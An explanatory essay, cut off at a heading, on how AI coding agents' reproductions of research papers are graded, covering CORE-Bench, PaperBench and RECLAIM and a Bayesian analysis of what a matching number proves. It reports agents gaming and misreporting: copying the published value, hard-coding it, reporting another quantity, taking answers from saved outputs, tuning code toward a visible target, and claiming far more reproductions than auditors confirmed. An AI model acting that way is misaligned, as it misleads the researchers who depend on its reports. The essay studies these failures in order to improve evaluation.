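# Matching published numbers as the test of an automated research reproduction

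## What is being compared when a reproduction is checked?

Automated research reproduction is the use of AI systems to rebuild the experiments and analyses in published papers. The usual way to judge an attempt is to compare its result with the number in the paper. Suppose a paper describes a new way to train an image classifier and reports that it labels 79.5% of the test images correctly. An AI agent reads the paper, writes its own code, trains the classifier and gets 79.3%. Most people would call that a success, but the agent could have reached this number in several ways. It may have built exactly the method in the paper. It may also have left out a component that contributes little, made a mistake that didn't lower the accuracy, or adjusted its settings until the accuracy came close to the figure it had already read.

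The published value, here 79.5%, is the *target*. The reproduced value *matches* the target if the two differ by no more than a stated tolerance.

The example is invented, but it closely resembles real cases. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a test for AI agents from 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and fixed one target per paper before any agent started. One target is an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images that a program must sort by land use. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for agents in a community effort to reproduce papers from another large conference, includes a sample log entry. The entry marks a claim as reproduced because the run measured an F1 score (a measure of classification that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.841 against a reported 0.843, "within noise". The guide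 also requires agents to publish their scripts and logs, so a reader can investigate further, but the verdict in the entry is based on comparing the two scores.

The agents in these efforts are coding agents, which are language models that can open files, write and change code, run commands, read error messages and try again. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) names OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as examples. For a reproduction, the agent reads the paper, writes a program, runs the experiment, compares the output with the published figures and writes a report, but these steps do not ensure that the program is the one the paper describes.

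Even an agent that tries to follow the paper closely has to guess its *unstated details*, the choices that the result depends on but the paper does not report. Papers often omit the seed, the number from which the computer generates the random choices in a training run or simulation. Training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. Reusing the seed repeats those values and that order, while a different seed gives a slightly different classifier. Hans and Bilionis list other details that the paper's materials need not include: the sampled training sets, the internal state of the training procedure, the conventions for preparing the data, and the rules for drawing the plots.

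Authors leave such things out for ordinary reasons. Papers have page limits, and most readers want the idea. Many settings are software library defaults that nobody consciously chose, and others are lab habits that seem too obvious to write down. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, observes that replication typically reveals underspecified details, and that filling them in takes the same kind of exploration as original research. Before running their agents, Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing each of their 100 experiments required, and could take the figure straight from the paper in only 20 cases. The problem also occurs outside machine learning. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had an agent redo 20 studies of US cancer registry data, and attributed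 47 of its 420 failures on individual claims to papers and documentation that left more than one analysis possible.

### Rerun, reimplementation and new-data replication

The 79.3% would mean something else if the agent had downloaded the authors' program and run it. A *rerun* executes the authors' code on their data. A *reimplementation*, which is what the agent in the example did, runs new code written from the paper's description on the same or equivalent data. A *new-data replication* repeats a study's method on newly collected data. *Reproduction* covers reruns and reimplementations, but not new-data replications.

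This way of dividing things follows Dreber and Johannesson (2025), in *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics*, who keep "reproducibility" for tests on the original data and "replicability" for tests on new data. They divide reproducibility into three types:

- Computational reproducibility is the extent to which the authors' own data and code yield the published results. A rerun tests this.
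- Recreate reproducibility is the extent to which someone can get the results from the information in the paper and the same data source, while lacking the authors' analysis code, their prepared dataset, or both. A reimplementation tests this.
- Robustness reproducibility is the extent to which the results survive other plausible analytical decisions on the same data. The agent with its 79.3% did not test this, because it was trying to make the authors' choices and not to vary them.

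Rerunning a paper's original code on its data does not always reproduce the results. In a 2023 working paper, Dreber and Johannesson describe an early attempt by Dewald, Thursby and Anderson (1986), who sought the data and code for 54 macroeconomics papers. They obtained both for nine papers and could reproduce the results of two. Success rates can be even lower when the analysis has to be recreated without the code. Black and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce four prominent finance papers that all drew on one field experiment. Judged by statistical significance, they could reproduce between 0% and 9% of the results in each paper.

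A matching rerun confirms that the authors' files produce the published number, but it doesn't reveal bugs in those files. A matching reimplementation also tests the paper's text, because the new code is written from the method described there. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) apply Dreber and Johannesson's scheme to AI agents and classify their own experiment as a reimplementation. The agents received the original data and an extracted description of the method, but never saw the original code or results.

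Other people use "reproduce" and "replicate" differently, sometimes in the opposite sense. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted several dozen publications by their usage. Some authors make no distinction between the two words, and the rest follow one of two conventions. In the older one, which goes back to Jon Claerbout's geophysics group at Stanford in the early 1990s, "reproducing" means running the original code on the original data. A 2009 machine learning workshop paper by Drummond swapped the terms, others copied it, and in 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, adopted definitions consistent with the swapped usage. In *PaperBench* (2025), a test in which agents rebuild machine learning papers from scratch, *replicating* a paper means writing code that *reproduces* the paper's results when it runs.

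| Activity | Dreber and Johannesson | ACM rules of 2016 | *PaperBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | computational reproducibility | replicability | not allowed |
| Reimplementation | recreate reproducibility | reproducibility | replication |
| New-data replication | direct replicability | no separate term | not part of the task |

The same term can have different meanings. Dreber and Johannesson use "direct replicability" to mean new data with the same design and the same analysis. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) uses it to cover deliberate changes to the implementation, including different analytical methods and statistical techniques. A success rate for "replication" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the agents were given and what they had to write.

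### What a match is taken to settle

People often take a match to show that the agent's code does what the paper says, that the published number is an accurate value for the quantity the paper names, and that the paper's scientific claim is true.

The answers can all differ. Suppose the images in the opening example are satellite photographs cut into overlapping tiles, and the paper states that the authors assigned tiles to the training and test sets at random. Many test tiles then show ground that also appears in the training tiles. The agent's code does exactly what the paper says, including the overlap, and gets 79.3%. The published number is still wrong, because the paper presents it as accuracy on unfamiliar images, and the classifier might get only 70% on photographs of new places. It is not yet known whether the new training method beats the standard one, because the agent never trained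 a classifier the standard way. The new method may well be better, since the overlap inflates both methods' scores.

Real targets have that last gap too. The 79.42% in *RECLAIM* comes from a paper on SharpZO, a technique that adapts image-and-text models without the backward pass that training normally needs. The paper's central claim is that SharpZO improves such adaptation. Salunkhe and colleagues picked the cheapest configuration that still supports this claim, and a run succeeds if the agent reaches the pinned accuracy, within tolerance, in an experiment it ran itself. This is a sensible way to keep costs down, but the target contains only one of the two numbers needed to show an improvement.

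A number that anyone can regenerate may still depend on choices that other competent analysts would have made differently. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, reanalysed published results under alternative choices and found that 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. The median effect was 99% of its published size. Findings in the cancer studies seem to depend less on such choices. Liu and colleagues took 579 findings that their agent had fully reproduced, and their automated analysis flagged 55 as possibly depending on one consequential choice. Experts reviewed ten of the 55. They saw no consequential change under a defensible alternative in nine, and the tenth needed more review.

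Robustness checks reuse the original data, so they cannot catch a result that was a fluke of that data. Catching one requires new data. Dreber and Johannesson cite the best-known attempt, in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies for a 2015 publication. Ninety-seven of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 35 of the replications found one in the same direction. An agent that recomputed all 97 results from the original data files and matched every one would not have shown that so few would replicate.

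Some evaluations check separately whether an agent read a source correctly and whether the source is right. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents that extract values from manufacturers' datasheets for hardware components, and it makes two checks. The first is whether the agent recovered what the datasheet states, with the right units and operating conditions. The second is whether the stated value holds up when an instrumented chamber measures the component under those conditions. Fixed code and the physical measurement determine the second result, and the agent has no part in either. An agent can therefore pass the first check by accurately reading a datasheet that is wrong. A reproduction rarely has such an independent instrument. The agent's run is both its reading of the paper and the measurement that checks the paper, so a match with the published number is used to answer both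 questions.

### When the text and the code disagree

A paper and its authors' code sometimes describe different methods, but asking whether the agent's code does what the paper says assumes that they match. *SciCoQA* (2026) collects 92 real discrepancies between 72 papers and their code, 42 from problem reports on GitHub and 50 from reproducibility studies. A case study in *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found similar inconsistencies in bioinformatics software, many more in some projects than in others. In seven of the papers that Salunkhe and colleagues used, a released configuration file or model description gives a setting that contradicts the text.

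Suppose the paper in the opening example gives a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) of 0.001, but the authors' configuration file has 0.0003, and the 79.5% was obtained with the file's value. An agent that follows the text might get 77%, while one that copies the file gets 79.5%. Which agent's reproduction is faithful?

There is a reasonable case for checking the code itself. Buckheit and Donoho wrote in 1995, paraphrasing Claerbout, that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the software and the instructions that generated the figures. Barba quotes the passage as the slogan of the reproducible research movement. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, likewise calls code the primary evidence behind computational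 publications. They are right on the narrow question of where a published number came from. Barba also reports that Donoho and colleagues objected to reimplementation on practical grounds, because if the new result differs from the old one, nobody can find out why without comparing both sides' code and data in detail.

Kohler and colleagues instead treat the publication as the source of truth, because they see publications as what communicates research. When a paper contradicts its own code or describes it incompletely, they classify the discrepancy as human error and do not count it against the agent. This seems the better choice for judging a reimplementation, because other researchers learn the method from the text and build on what it describes, and anyone who wants to test the code can rerun it.

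From here on, *faithful* means carrying out the method and protocol the paper describes, whatever number results. If the paper omits a detail, several implementations can all be faithful and still produce different numbers. Rerunning the authors' own code can be unfaithful when that code conflicts with the text. In the learning-rate example, the faithful agent is the one that got 77%, although the other agent matched the published number.

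## How are automated reproductions graded now?

A grader that checks only the final number would pass the agent that copied the learning rate from the configuration file and fail the agent that followed the paper. Current graders usually check more than that, but how much more varies. The differences are clearest in benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), because their developers have to write the rule down. In CORE-Bench, a program compares the agent's answers with an answer key. In PaperBench, a language model grades the agent's code and results separately. In RECLAIM, a language model checks one number and traces how the agent obtained it.

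### CORE-Bench: rerunning the authors' code

All the tasks in *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) are reruns of code from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The code and data for every paper are on CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish programs as self-contained packages. At the hardest of three levels, an agent gets the code, the data and a README file. It has to install the software libraries, work out which command to run, run it, and use the output to answer set questions. A typical answer is a neural network's test accuracy after epoch 10 (its tenth pass through the training data), or a correlation that appears only in a plot.

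To make the answer key, Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times themselves. From the three results they computed a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one more run 95% of the time. The agent's answer is correct if it falls inside this range. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the standard formula is

*m* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3)

where 4.30 comes from Student's t distribution and allows for how little three runs reveal about the spread. If a classifier scored 79.2%, 79.5% and 79.8%, then *m* is 79.5, *s* is 0.3, and the interval runs from about 78.0% to 81.0%. An agent that reported 79.3% would pass, and so would one that reported 78.1%.

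The formula matters for only 17 of the 181 questions, the ones whose answers vary from run to run. For the other 164, the interval shrinks to a single value, which the agent has to report. Many tasks have several questions, and the agent gets credit for a task only if it answers all of them correctly. Every task includes at least one question that is hard to guess, such as one with an open-ended numerical answer.

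The answer key contains the output of the developers' own runs, which may differ from the numbers printed in the paper. Siegel and colleagues say they wanted to measure whether agents can run research code, not to check the papers. A perfect score therefore shows only that an agent can run other people's code.

In 2024 the best agent solved 21% of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, later ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code and got far better results than the benchmark's developers had with their own scaffold (the program around a language model that lets it run commands and read files). The developers spent three days validating Carlini's results, according to their announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Part of the improvement came from correcting a few grading errors by hand, according to the Holistic Agent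 Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

Because the scores were high, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined how the top agents had earned them in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They used language models to flag suspicious steps in the agents' logs, then inspected the flagged tasks themselves. They looked for answers marked wrong although the agent had done the task properly, and answers marked right although the agent had run the wrong procedure or computed the wrong quantity. For every task, they also checked whether the agent could have skipped the work.

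They found 15 faulty tasks, with problems such as wrong answer keys, badly worded questions and tasks that nobody could solve. They also found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts because the files given to the agent already contained the answer, for example in output saved from an earlier run. An agent could copy the number without running anything. Checking against the prediction interval doesn't detect this, because the copied number is correct. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems.

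Each of the 20 tasks had a shortcut, but agents did not necessarily take it. Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the bad tasks, added ten new ones, and tested 20 combinations of model and scaffold on the resulting set of 39. The best agent solved all 39, and several others solved 38, so shortcuts do not explain most of the success, and current agents can rerun well-packaged code. The choice of scaffold still makes a large difference. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex program and 51.3% in the benchmark developers' scaffold.

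### PaperBench: marks for code, execution and results

In OpenAI's *PaperBench*, an agent gets one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), with some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code to reproduce the paper's results. The agent may search the web but may not open the authors' repository or anyone else's replication. The developers searched the logs for forbidden web addresses and disqualified 10 of their 646 runs for using them.

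The agent has to submit a script that runs its whole reproduction. After the agent finishes, the developers copy the submission to a clean machine and run the script there. This lets them distinguish results that the code produces from results that the agent typed in.

A language model, the judge, then marks the submission against a rubric in the form of a tree. The top of the tree is a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. It branches into individual contributions, then into experiments, and so on until each item is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these items in total, and the judge gives each one a pass or a fail. The items are of three kinds. The examples below concern a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget when someone trains it further:

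- **Code development.** The agent has written code that generates a particular model's predictions on a test set, grades them by exact match, and builds two datasets from them as the paper describes.
- **Execution.** The submitted script has run the evaluation of one forecasting method, with its "frequency prior" component removed, on every configuration in one of the paper's tables, and has recorded the F1 scores.
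- **Result match.** The recorded scores show that removing this component lowers the average F1 score for every model, dataset and training setup.

The result-match item concerns the direction of an effect and does not mention a published number, so an agent whose F1 scores were all ten points below the paper's could still pass it. But the effect has to appear in every setup, so an agent that got one comparison backwards would fail even if it got one score exactly right. This comes closer to testing the paper's scientific claim than a single accuracy figure would.

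The marks then move up the tree. Each item has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its neighbours, not its difficulty, and each branch scores the weighted average of the items below it:

branch score = (sum of weight × score) ÷ (sum of weights)

Suppose an experiment has a code item of weight 1, an execution item of weight 1 and a result item of weight 2. An agent that writes the right code and runs it, but fails the result item, scores (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4, or 50%. If this experiment has weight 3 in the paper, and the agent scores 100% on the only other experiment, which has weight 1, the final score is (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) ÷ 4, or 62.5%.

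The developers added the code and execution items to give partial credit, so that scores rise gradually as agents improve, not because they distrusted matches. They write that a rubric could consist of result items alone, since "matching results replicates the paper by definition". They also considered using code items alone, but rejected the idea because nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it.

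The code items give some protection against an unfaithful match, since an agent that reaches the result by the wrong method should lose marks for its code. It still keeps its marks for the result, because the judge isn't given the source code when it grades a result-match item. In the invented experiment above, an agent that failed the code and execution items but passed the result item would score 50%, the same as an agent with the right method and the wrong result. Readers have to look at the individual items to tell the two apart.

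Early scores on PaperBench were low. In the 2025 paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 reached 24.4% when the developers stopped it from finishing early. The developers also recruited people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs. On three of the benchmark's papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The newest scores under full grading are not much higher. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) lists 29.45% for Codex with GPT-5.5. Its own system, AiScientist, scored 30.52% with one underlying model and 33.73% with another. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer one would perform. Its example is MLE-bench, a test built on machine learning competitions,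 where the best score rose from 17% to 64% in sixteen months.

Some reported PaperBench scores are much higher, but they may not measure the same thing. One online leaderboard for *PaperBench* lists the model Kimi K2.5 at 63.5% without stating which version of the test it took. In a cheaper version, Code-Dev, nobody runs the submission and the judge marks only the code items. On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4%. The developers found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions (0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so a Code-Dev score is a poor guide to whether an agent can produce the results.

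*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, is a similar but separate test of more recent models. It covers 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, and agents have to operate specialised simulation software. As in PaperBench, the graders rerun each submission from scratch and mark it against a weighted rubric. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59.08% and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 58.17%. But if a full reproduction requires more than 90% of the marks, GPT-6 Astra reproduced 13 of the 93 papers and Fable 5.1 reproduced 12. UniPat AI found that agents often build the model and run it, then fail to produce valid evidence for the paper's claim. UniPat AI also disagrees with OpenAI about what a match means, writing that "matching a reported value is not sufficient" and that the value must come from a valid experiment.

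### RECLAIM: one number and an audit

Salunkhe and colleagues went back to a single number per paper, but added an investigation of where it came from. Reproducing the EuroSAT accuracy of 79.42% takes unusually little time, an estimated 0.07 hours (about four minutes) on an Nvidia H100. The longest tasks in the set can take up to 96 hours. The agent receives the paper, links to whatever its authors released, and the target value, but has to work out from the paper which configuration produced that value.

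The tasks fall into three groups, depending on what was released with the paper. Thirty-four papers come with code, data and weights (the numbers a trained model has learned), so the agent can simply rerun the code. Another 33 lack the weights, so the agent has to train the model first. The remaining 33 have no released code, so the agent has to reimplement the method.

When an agent finishes, another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits the run. It treats the claims in the agent's report as unproven. For each reported number, it looks for the command that produced it and checks whether the agent used the right data and procedure and ran the experiment at full scale. If the logs are inconclusive, the auditor can write a script to recompute the number from the agent's saved output, but it never repeats the experiment.

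The auditor then scores the run from 0 to 10. A run needs at least 8 to count as reproduced, which requires both a match and a sound record of how the agent got it. A result just outside the tolerance gets a 7 if everything else is in order. A serious violation brings the score to 0 regardless of the result. Serious violations include copying the value from the paper, writing it into the program as a constant, and reporting some other quantity in its place. The auditor found serious violations in 53 runs.

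Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents once on each paper, for 400 attempts in all. The auditor confirmed 73 reproductions:

| Agent | Code, data and weights released (34 papers) | Weights missing (33 papers) | Code missing (33 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Best rate | 41% | 27% | 15% |

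Even with everything available, the best agent failed on most papers. Scores on CORE-Bench are near-perfect, but both the tasks and the models differ. CORE-Bench's capsules come from a site that exists to make code easy to run, while RECLAIM's agents had to work with whatever the authors had put online. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these rates describe cheaper models and probably understate what the best agents of 2026 could do. Each agent had one attempt per paper, so small differences in the table mean little. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 41% with everything released to 12% without code is too large to put down to chance, but its drop from 41% to 27% could be chance.

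The agents themselves claimed 128 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 accounted for much of the excess, claiming 43 when the auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, claiming 19 of the 27 that the auditor confirmed. An agent's own verdict is a poor substitute for a check, and the organisers of the ICML 2026 reproduction challenge told their judge to treat such verdicts as untrusted. The auditor also makes mistakes, although its "reproduced" verdicts agreed fairly closely with those of three human graders (an F1 score of 0.82).

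The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. When successful agents had to rebuild something, they compared the rebuilt part with a number reported in the paper before running the full experiment. Published numbers therefore help agents find their own bugs, a benefit that is lost in systems with blinded targets. Lack of computing time was rarely the problem, since failed attempts used on average 29% of their allowance.

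In another 76 runs, slightly more than the 73 that passed, the agent followed a procedure that Salunkhe and colleagues regard as faithful, but its results fell outside the tolerance. They could not say how many of these misses were the agent's fault, because nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers, and a different seed or different hardware might account for some. In nine other runs, the agent's main failure was reporting a number that came with the authors' files. A grader that only compared numbers could have passed those nine and would have failed all 76.

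### The case for comparing numbers

There are good reasons to use a plain comparison, the most obvious being that grading with rubrics takes a lot of time and money. PaperBench's developers found that an expert needs tens of hours to mark the attempts on a single paper. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. Their automated judge reduced the cost of marking to about $66 per submission. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, marking one attempt at each of the 20 papers still cost about $832. Some researchers therefore skip part of the grading. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used Code-Dev because full grading requires running the submissions, so it did not test whether the agents' code produced the papers' results.

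Comparing a number with a target costs almost nothing once the experiment has run. The run itself can be expensive. RECLAIM's 396 started runs cost $4,835, and GPU time made up 78% of that. But any grading scheme that evaluates results requires the agent to run the experiment.

Matching is also more objective than a judge's opinion. Once people have agreed on the target and the tolerance, anyone who compares the numbers gets the same verdict. A language model may give different verdicts on the same submission, as PaperBench acknowledges about its own judge. Verdicts can also vary between models. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI-Researcher, a system that writes whole research papers, in which language models compared its papers with human ones. The share rated comparable ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on which model did the judging.

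That is an extreme case, because overall quality is a much vaguer criterion than whether a particular piece of code exists. On individual rubric items, PaperBench's judge agreed with human markers about as well as RECLAIM's auditor did. Still, a judge may mark down correct code that is organised in an unfamiliar way, or give too much credit for a well-written report. Style doesn't affect a numerical comparison, and the agent can reach the result by any route.

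A fixed numerical target also makes systems easier to compare. A target of 79.42% is the same for an agent from DeepSeek as for one from Meta, and will be the same next year. Rubric scores depend partly on the judge, and PaperBench's developers expect judges to improve. Better judges would make new scores more accurate but harder to compare with old ones. This matters to companies that track progress between models. OpenAI, for example, lists a ten-paper version of PaperBench among the tests of AI self-improvement in its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex.

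The argument for a fixed target is even stronger when the grade is used in training. Hughes trains an agent to replicate papers and uses the score from an automatically generated rubric as its reward. An agent trained this way may learn what raises the judge's score as well as how to do the research. A fixed target removes the judge, but an agent rewarded for matching may learn to reach the published number by any available means.

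I would not want to lose these advantages, but

 the objectivity extends only to the comparison itself. People still choose the target, the tolerance and the answer key, and they make mistakes. Among CORE-Bench's 15 faulty tasks were some with wrong answer keys, where a program compared the agent's number perfectly objectively with the wrong value. The comparison also cannot reveal whether a correct number came from an experiment or from a saved file. Matching is a cheap and fair way to rank agents that are all honestly attempting the task, and it depends on something else to establish that they are.

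### Papers chosen because they reproduce

Matching also works well in benchmarks because the developers often choose papers that suit it. Siegel and colleagues started with 5,090 CodeOcean capsules and used ten criteria to select 90. The code had to finish in under 45 minutes, the results had to vary little between runs, and the team had to be able to reproduce them on their own machines. Because they were testing agents rather than the literature, they saw no need to include irreproducible papers.

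UniPat AI is similarly strict. Before a paper enters PaperBenchX, an expert must build a working reproduction, run it successfully, and run it again from a clean copy. For *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind ten papers how to reproduce their results. Experts turned the answers into 96 candidate claims and dropped 11 after a second review. The best agent succeeded 53% of the time on the remaining 85, under a five-point scale that covers the method as well as the accuracy of the result. Salunkhe and colleagues observe that most reproduction benchmarks keep only papers whose code is already public and already runs.

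Testing agents on results that a person has already reproduced with the same materials makes sense, because an agent that fails has probably made a mistake that its developers can learn from. If a result were impossible to reproduce, even the best possible agent would fail, and an agent that matched the number would deserve suspicion.

But the selection removes most of the wrong originals before agents are tested, at least those whose numbers nobody can regenerate. Such papers are common outside benchmarks. Siegel and colleagues looked at 28 papers with code and data from a 2022 machine learning reproducibility challenge and found that only 18 were completely reproducible. Some wrong originals also survive the selection. If test images overlap with training images, as in the satellite example, the original code will produce the same inflated accuracy every time, and the paper will pass all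 of CORE-Bench's criteria.

RECLAIM and PaperBench are less protected against wrong targets. For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues checked that each paper's materials were available but did not reproduce the results first, so some of their 100 targets may be wrong. PaperBench's developers chose papers that ICML had selected for special presentation and worked closely with their authors. But the developers found that the authors' code was often incomplete or buggy, and did not expect it to earn full marks.

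Siegel and colleagues regenerated the numbers in CORE-Bench three times before using them to grade an agent. Someone who gives the same agent a paper published last week usually has only the published number, without independent evidence that it can be regenerated.

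## How strong is a match as evidence?

If the agent matches the number in last week's paper, how confident its user should be that the code is faithful depends on how confident the user was before the run and how often unfaithful code would also have matched.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. Let F stand for "the reproduction is faithful", U for "the reproduction is unfaithful" and M for "the result matches the target". P(M | F) is then the probability of a match if the reproduction is faithful. After a match, the rule gives

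P(F | M) = P(M | F) × P(F) ÷ P(M)

P(U | M) = P(M | U) × P(U) ÷ P(M)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(M), the overall chance of a match, and leaves

P(F | M) ÷ P(U | M) = [P(F) ÷ P(U)] × [P(M | F) ÷ P(M | U)]

The left side is the odds that the reproduction is faithful after the match, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a match is if the reproduction is faithful than if it is not. If the ratio is 1, a match does not change the odds.

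### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative guesses. Before the run, the user thinks the agent is as likely as not to write faithful code, so the odds are 1 to 1. Faithful code would match the published numbers 80% of the time, and would otherwise miss because of an unlucky seed or a detail the paper leaves out. Unfaithful code would match 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, so a match raises the odds that the code is faithful to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8 ÷ 9, or about 89%.

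Now suppose the agent can see the target and keep revising its code to try to match it, and that unfaithful code then ends in a match 60% of the time. The ratio falls to 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33, and a match raises the probability to only 57%. Extra attempts might also help faithful code match more often, but even if it always matched, the probability would reach only 62.5%.

Finally, suppose the published number is also inflated, perhaps because the authors reported the best of several runs. Faithful code now tends to fall short and matches only 30% of the time. If an agent adjusts the code to close the gap, the code is no longer faithful. If unfaithful code still reaches the target 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.5, and a match is evidence against faithfulness, lowering its probability from 50% to 33%.

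| Situation | Faithful code matches | Unfaithful code matches | Likelihood ratio | Probability of faithfulness after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound target, no revising toward it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
| Inflated target, no revising toward it | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 75% |
| Sound target, agent revises until it matches | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57% |
| Inflated target, agent revises until it matches | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33% |

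The starting odds matter too. If the agent correctly reproduces only one in five papers like this one, the odds start at 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 8 then raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%, instead of the 89% it would give from even odds.

RECLAIM gives a rough check on the assumed 0.8 chance that faithful code matches. Salunkhe and colleagues graded 73 runs as confirmed reproductions and 76 as apparently faithful misses, so about half of the faithful runs matched, or more if some of the misses were really agent errors. If the chance is 0.5 instead, and unfaithful code still matches 10% of the time, the probability that a match came from faithful code falls from 89% to 83%.

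The match rate for unfaithful code is harder to estimate because it averages over very different mistakes. Suppose seven in ten unfaithful programs contain a serious error, such as scrambled labels, and match 2% of the time. The other three lack a component that contributes little, and match 30% of the time. The average is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30, or about 0.1, as in the example. But the likelihood ratio is 40 against the serious error and less than 3 against the missing component. A match can therefore be good evidence that the code has no serious error but poor evidence that it implements the whole method.

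### When several numbers match

Most papers report many numbers, so one way to strengthen the evidence is to match more of them. Suppose the agent matches both the accuracy and the F1 score, and each match alone has a ratio of 8. Multiplying the ratios gives 64, which would raise the probability from 50% to 98%.

The multiplication is only valid if the two matches are independent once it is settled whether the code is faithful. Otherwise, the ratio for the second match has to take the first one as given:

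P(M₂ | M₁, F) ÷ P(M₂ | M₁, U)

Accuracy and F1 come from the same predictions, so an unfaithful program that has already matched the accuracy will probably get close to the right F1 score too, say 70% of the time. If faithful code does so 90% of the time, the second ratio is only 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. The combined ratio is about 10, and the probability that the code is faithful rises from 89% to 91%.

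Matches are also weaker evidence when the results share data. An agent may split a dataset into training and test images differently from the authors, and use that split for every experiment. If the change leaves one result within tolerance, it will probably leave the others there too. Tuning a single setting can also produce several matches. An agent that adjusts the learning rate until the accuracy is right gets the F1 score, precision and recall from the same adjusted classifier. In the extreme case, the agent computes twenty metrics from the authors' saved predictions, and all twenty matches together are no stronger evidence than one match.

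The most useful second number is one that an unfaithful program would probably miss even after matching the first. Suppose the paper reports that accuracy falls from 79.5% to 75.5% when a component is removed. A program that never contained the component has nothing to remove, so it can't reproduce the fall. A result on another dataset is also useful, provided the agent keeps the same settings. So is an intermediate quantity such as the number of weights in the model, which depends on how the agent built the model, not on how well the agent trained it.

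However, the numbers need some connection for a match on one to support the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Marc Lange's use of "arbitrary conjunctions", statements whose parts have nothing to do with each other. Confirming that 17 is prime does nothing to confirm that the sun contains helium, even if the two claims are joined with "and". A results table can be like this if a separate program produced each row. Matching the first row is then little evidence about the program that produced the fifth.

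### Does it matter how the agent got there?

In the worked example, revising toward the target cut the probability from 89% to 57%, although the final code could have been the same either way. Two agents could submit identical programs that both get 79.3%, even if one wrote the program straight from the paper and the other arrived at it after forty attempts with the target in view. Both programs are faithful or neither is, so it seems odd that the match should support one more than the other.

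Philosophers have long argued about the same puzzle in science. They disagree about whether a result supports a theory more when the theory yields it without anyone having used it to build the theory (*prediction*) than when someone built the theory to fit it (*accommodation*). *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) discusses a version of the puzzle from Alan Musgrave, who thought it absurd that evidence could support a theory differently depending on how a scientist arrived at the theory. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

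For a reproduction, the "theory" is the claim that the agent's code carries out the paper's method, and the "result" is the published number. A reproduction can count as a prediction, rather than an accommodation, if the agent did not use the published number to design the code. This follows the newer of two definitions that *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) explains, under which a theory predicts a result if nobody used the result to design the theory. The older definition requires that nobody yet knew the result, which would rule out every reproduction because the published number is always older than the code.

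#### The view that only the fit matters

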